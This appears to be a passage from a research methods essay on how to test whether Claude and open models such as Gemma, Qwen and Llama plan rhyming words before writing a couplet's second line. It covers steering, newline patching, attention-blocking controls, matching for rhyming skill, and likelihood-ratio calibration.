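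Even in the larger Gemma models, the evidence for planning a specific word is much weaker than for planning a rhyme sound. Maar and colleagues tried steering at the newline to make a line end in "night" rather than "light", or the reverse. The probability of the chosen word changed by at most 20 percentage points in Gemma 2 9B and 50 in Gemma 3 27B. They tested only one first line and calculated the steering vector from a handful of poems. They suggest that planning for specific words may emerge in larger models such as Claude.

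Differences in method explain other differences in results. In Jacopin's sweeps with prompts that stopped just before the rhyme, the best steering gave the injected word a probability of 48% in Gemma 2 2B and 85% in Llama 3.2 1B, but under 1% in the Qwen3 models. He used features from different makers' transcoders. In one Qwen3 model, injecting a different feature increased the effect nearly 10,000-fold. A weak result with such features may reflect the transcoder more than the model.

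Findings on Gemma 2 2B still conflict on one point. Jacopin's earlier paper reports that six methods that don't use transcoder features all failed to redirect the model's rhymes, including steering with differences between rhyme groups, which succeeded less than 0.5% of the time. Maar and colleagues report that this kind of steering works at the last word in every model they tested, including Gemma 2 2B. The position or layer of the steering could explain the difference, but neither study tests this.

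The disagreement over backward planning in Qwen3 is more serious, because backward planning is the part of the claim that a test on text can detect. Nobody has tried both exchanging the openings and the regeneration test on the same set of lines. Until someone does, it is unclear whether Qwen3 writes the earlier words of a line to fit its rhyme or whether one of the tests gives the wrong answer.

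## Checking the tests on open models before applying them to Claude

Before interpreting a positive result from Claude, an experimenter needs to know what besides planning could have produced it. Open models can help because researchers have already studied the internals of some of them. A test that uses only a model's text can be evidence about a hidden mechanism only if its results differ between models that have the mechanism and models that lack it.

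The regeneration test already fails this requirement as a test for a plan at the newline. Maar and colleagues ran it on 12 models, each in a base version, trained only to continue text, and a version trained further to follow instructions, except for Qwen3 32B, which has no public base version. All 23 versions passed, but only two of the 12 models, Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 27B, responded strongly to steering at the newline. If Claude passed too, that would be some evidence that it prepares its lines for their rhymes, but no evidence that it keeps a plan at the newline.

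How far a model scores above chance could be more informative than whether it does. Maar and colleagues observed better planning in the models that use the newline, but leave open whether the newline is the reason. Larger models also rhyme better, so this comparison needs models of similar rhyming skill.

### Running the same prompts on four open models

A reasonable starting set has four models:

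- Gemma 3 27B, whose rhymes change when researchers patch the newline
- Qwen3 32B and Llama 3.1 70B, whose rhymes change only when researchers patch the last word of the first line
- Gemma 2 2B, in which neither Nainani and colleagues nor Jacopin found a plan

With 60 pairs of first lines and 50 samples for each line, the four models would write 24,000 second lines. The experimenter should use only what an API would return, sampling at temperature 1, ignoring token probabilities, and scoring the lines with the program that will later score Claude's. Whoever settles the borderline cases shouldn't know which model wrote which line. The experimenter can also run the prefill tests, because an open model will continue any text.

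These models' internal mechanisms are less certain than the list suggests. Ma and Rui found near-zero rates at the newline in Qwen3 32B and Llama 3.1 70B, but the intervals reach 5% and 7%. The rates also come from only five pairs of first lines, so other poems could behave differently. Gemma 2 2B is a doubtful example of an improviser, because it also passed the regeneration test.

So the four models can be used to check whether a test distinguishes a plan at the newline from reliance on the last word, but not whether it distinguishes preparation from improvisation, because there is no open model that is agreed to improvise.

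### Making a model that cannot prepare

An experimenter can turn any open model into an improviser by blocking some of its attention while it writes the first four words of the second line. The block covers the last word of the first line and everything after it in that line, including the newline. Attention is the only way a transformer can get information from earlier tokens, so the four words can't depend on the required rhyme. They can still fit the subject, because the model can attend to the rest of the first line. The experimenter then lifts the block and lets the model finish.

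In the sound-swap test, a classifier should then be right half the time on these four-word openings. If the result differs from that by more than sampling error, the software or the scoring is faulty. The procedure is more useful for the regeneration test, because how often the model restores the rhyme family from blocked openings measures how much the subject alone favours that family.

Blocking attention might also make the lines worse in ways unrelated to rhyme. To check, the experimenter can instead block attention to an unimportant word in the middle of the first line and see whether the results change.

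Comparing the normal model with one in which only the newline is blocked addresses Anthropic's claim directly. A text test for newline planning would have to tell the two apart. That would be hard with Gemma 3 27B, which still prepares the rhyme well from the last word alone.

### Looking inside, poem by poem

After the text-only run, the experimenter repeats the test on the same poems with access to the models' internals. For each pair of first lines, they patch the newline, as Ma and Rui did, and count how often the rhyme switches. Each pair then has two scores, one from the text-only run and one from patching.

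Switching rates in Gemma 3 27B vary widely from pair to pair. If a text test detects newline planning, pairs with high switching rates should tend to have large effects in the text. With 60 pairs, a correlation must be at least about 0.25 to be unlikely to arise by chance. Comparing pairs within one model holds size, training and tokeniser constant, unlike a comparison between models. However, some pairs may have strong effects on both measures simply because their rhymes are easy, so the analysis should control for how often the model rhymes each pair.

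The patching needs its own controls. Ma and Rui replaced activity at the last word with zeros, or with activity from an unrelated sentence about the weather, and the new rhyme almost never appeared. Jacopin patched a mid-line token where the two prompts were still identical, which should change nothing. When an early version of his program failed this check, he found a fault in the program.

The two runs should also use the same software. Jacopin reports that one of his main results fell from 0.777 to 0.687 on identical weights because the software running the model changed. An experimenter who collected text from a hosting company and studied the model's internals on another machine could mistake such a difference for a finding.

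Patching shows whether the newline matters, but not what the model represents there. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) provides tools that split the activity at every layer of Gemma 3 into features, for five model sizes up to 27B. It also includes multi-layer versions for tracing how features affect one another. A researcher could use these tools to look for "rabbit" and "habit" features at the newline in a model known to use it, much as Anthropic did in Claude. None of the five studies of open models did this.

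A quicker option is the tool that turns a model's internal activity into written descriptions. Neuronpedia (2026), a website for exploring models' internals, offers versions trained by Anthropic for Gemma 3 27B and Llama 3.3 70B. It allows 120 requests an hour, enough to cover the newline after each of the 120 first lines. These versions don't exactly match the patching experiments, because the Gemma version reads layer 41, whereas patching the newline worked best at layer 33, and Ma and Rui tested Llama 3.1, not 3.3. The descriptions also include invented details, so they are better for suggesting which words to look for than for deciding whether a poem was planned.

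### Separating planning from rhyming skill

All of Maar and colleagues' planning measures rise with rhyming skill. When they kept only cases in which the models rhymed reliably, the measures' results began to conflict. Model size is a poor substitute for measuring rhyming skill directly. For example, Gemma 3 1B rhymed slightly better than Qwen3 8B when both were instruction-tuned.

The remedy is to use first lines that every model can rhyme. The experimenter samples a preliminary batch of second lines and keeps the first lines that every model rhymes at least 80% of the time. The models then write new second lines for these, and the experimenter keeps all the new lines, including those that fail to rhyme.

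This takes many candidate pairs. If each of four models could rhyme 70% of first lines, independently of the others, only 24% of lines would suit all four. Both lines of a pair have to qualify, so finding 60 pairs would take about 1,000 candidates. The real number should be lower because a line that is easy for one model tends to be easy for the rest. If most of the poems still have to be dropped because Gemma 2 2B can't rhyme them, it is better to leave that model out of the matched comparison.

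Matching can also hide a real difference. Planning may be one reason some models rhyme better, and the poems every model can rhyme are probably those where planning helps least. The experimenter should therefore report results for all poems alongside the matched ones.

Comparing the base and instruction-tuned versions of one model is a further check. Steering at the newline affects both versions of Gemma 3 27B, while instruction tuning generally improves rhyming. If the tuned version scores much higher on a text test, the test is probably measuring something other than use of the newline.

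A base model that misses a rhyme could still have planned ahead, but for an unsuitable word. Nainani and colleagues compared the base and tuned versions of Gemma 2 2B on programming tasks that the tuned version had solved. The base version solved all 11 tasks where the tuned version had improvised, but only seven of the 13 where the tuned version had planned. In some of these failures, the base version had planned towards the wrong token.

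### Matching the prompt format

The prompts also have to match. Small base models may need a few rhyming lines in the prompt before they rhyme at all, and if so, every model should get the same lines.

Chat formatting can also make a plan harder to find, which is a less obvious problem. Anthropic's couplet prompt and the prompts in most of the open-model studies put the newline immediately before the second line. When a user asks a chat model for the second line of a couplet, several tokens marking the change of speaker come between the first line and the reply. A plan could be represented at any of these tokens. An experimenter who patched only the newline might find no effect and wrongly conclude that the model had no plan before the reply.

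Calibration therefore has to use the same layout as the test on Claude. In the prefill tests on Haiku 4.5, the newline comes right before the second line, but for Opus 4.6, the first line has to be in the user's message. The experimenter should run the instruction-tuned open models in the same chat layout and patch every token between the last word of the first line and the start of the reply.

### How much a positive result is worth

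A likelihood ratio measures how strongly a test result favours one explanation. For a positive result, it is the share of models with the mechanism that test positive, divided by the share of models without the mechanism that test positive.

As an invented example, suppose an experimenter tries a test on eight open models. Both models with a newline plan test positive, and so do four of the six without one. The likelihood ratio is (2/2) ÷ (4/6), or 1.5. If the odds that Claude has a newline plan were even before the test, a positive result from Claude would raise them to 1.5 to 1, a probability of 60%. If the starting probability were instead 17%, the rate among the 12 open models (two in 12), the same result would raise it to 23%.

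Even the ratio of 1.5 is uncertain, because it comes from so few models. A common small-sample correction adds one positive and one negative result to each group. This lowers the ratio to (3/4) ÷ (5/8), or 1.2, which would raise a 50% probability only to 55%.

| Invented result on eight open models | Corrected ratio if Claude is positive | Even odds become | Corrected ratio if Claude is negative | Even odds become |
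|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive in 2 of 2 newline models and 4 of 6 others | 1.2 | 55% | 0.67 | 40% |
| Positive in 2 of 2 newline models and 0 of 6 others | 6 | 86% | 0.29 | 22% |

The second row is the best possible result with these eight models. Testing more poems would make each model's result more reliable but wouldn't increase the number of models. To show with 95% confidence that a test detects more than 80% of newline planners, researchers would need it to succeed on 14 out of 14 of them, but they have found only two.

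Both are Gemma models, which makes the problem worse, because a test that separated them from Qwen and Llama might be detecting a feature of Gemma's verse, such as frequent use of certain stock phrases. Gemma 3 12B is therefore the most useful model to add. It belongs to the same family as the 27B model, but patching at the newline doesn't change its rhymes, so a test that is positive on both sizes is not detecting use of the newline.

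Running several text tests doesn't solve the problem either. Two tests with ratios of 1.5 each would have a combined ratio of 2.25 only if their errors were independent. The sound-swap and regeneration tests both measure whether the early words suit the rhyme, so a model that passes one for a reason other than planning will often pass the other too.

### How far the calibration carries over to Claude

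A test can perform differently when it moves to a new setting or group of patients, which medical researchers call the spectrum effect (Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin, 2016, *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis*). The change matters most when it alters the likelihood ratio, which Elie and Coste (2008) call spectrum bias in *A methodological framework to distinguish spectrum effects from spectrum biases*. Elie and Coste could look for this bias in cervical smears because they had data on 1,781 women, whereas the calibration for Claude has only a handful of models, none of them from Anthropic.

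The open models with known internals go up to 70 billion parameters, and Anthropic doesn't publish Claude's size. The results also show no trend with size that could be extended to Claude, because Gemma 3 27B uses the newline and the much larger Llama 3.1 70B apparently does not.

*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* suggests a reason why training might affect planning. When a model learns from existing text, the correct next word always follows, even if the model failed to prepare for it. A model that learns from rewards for its own output has to continue from its own mistakes, so it may be under more pressure to plan. Companies differ in how much they train with rewards, so two models of the same size could end up with different planning habits. However, Hanna and Ameisen point out that Gemma 2 2B combines several facts to answer a question through pathways similar to those in the far larger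 Claude. That is some reason to expect mechanisms to carry over from open models to Claude, but the open models already differ among themselves on rhyme.

Tokenisation is the easiest difference to control. In Maar and colleagues' data, about 70% of the rhyming words were single tokens for the Gemma models, against 51% for Llama 3 and Qwen3. When they used only first lines whose last word was a single token in every model, their results hardly changed. Short, common rhyme words should therefore keep this problem small. Leaving out the comma at the end of the first line removes another difference between the model families.

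These uncertainties are a reason to test Claude only when the question is about Claude itself. Open models are the better choice for studying whether language models in general plan their rhymes. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026) advises researchers to use open models wherever possible. Those who can't should review how the closed model threatens their conclusions, choose remedies, and document both the threats and the remedies. Checking the tests on open models first is one such remedy.

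Anthropic could provide a much better calibration without releasing any weights. It could publish the second lines of a few thousand couplets from Claude 3.5 Haiku, half written normally and half written with the planned words suppressed at the newline. Outsiders could then check whether their text tests distinguish the two halves. Suppressing features strongly can make lines odd in other ways, so the set should also include lines written with unrelated features suppressed just as strongly.

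### What each outcome would allow an experimenter to say

Before testing Claude, the experimenter should finish the calibration and register how they will interpret each combination of results. Otherwise they may be tempted to trust the calibration only when Claude's result is interesting.

| Result on the open models | If Claude is positive | If Claude is negative |
|---|---|---|
| Positive even when the model could not see the required rhyme | Nothing about planning, because the test has a fault or is measuring the subject | Nothing until the experimenter finds the cause |
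| Positive on all normal models, negative under the block | Claude uses the required rhyme before the last word; where it does so remains unknown | Claude prepares less than the open models do, or too little for this test to detect |
| Positive only on models that rhyme well, with no difference on matched poems | Claude rhymes well | Claude may rhyme poorly on these prompts |
| Positive on Gemma models of every size, negative on the others | Claude's verse resembles Gemma's in some way | Claude's verse lacks whatever the test detects in Gemma's |
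| Positive only on the two newline models, on matched poems | Moderate evidence for a newline plan, if the calibration carries over | Moderate evidence against a newline plan, on the same condition |
| Positive on the newline models, and strongest on the poems where patching the newline has most effect | Somewhat better evidence for a newline plan, though still indirect | Somewhat better evidence against a newline plan in these poems |
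| Negative on all models, including the newline models | Claude differs from the open models in some way that needs a new explanation | Nothing, because the test may be too weak to detect planning |

The published regeneration results make the second row the most likely for that test. The last two planning rows would require a text test that can detect whether the model uses the newline, and nobody has yet shown that such a test exists.
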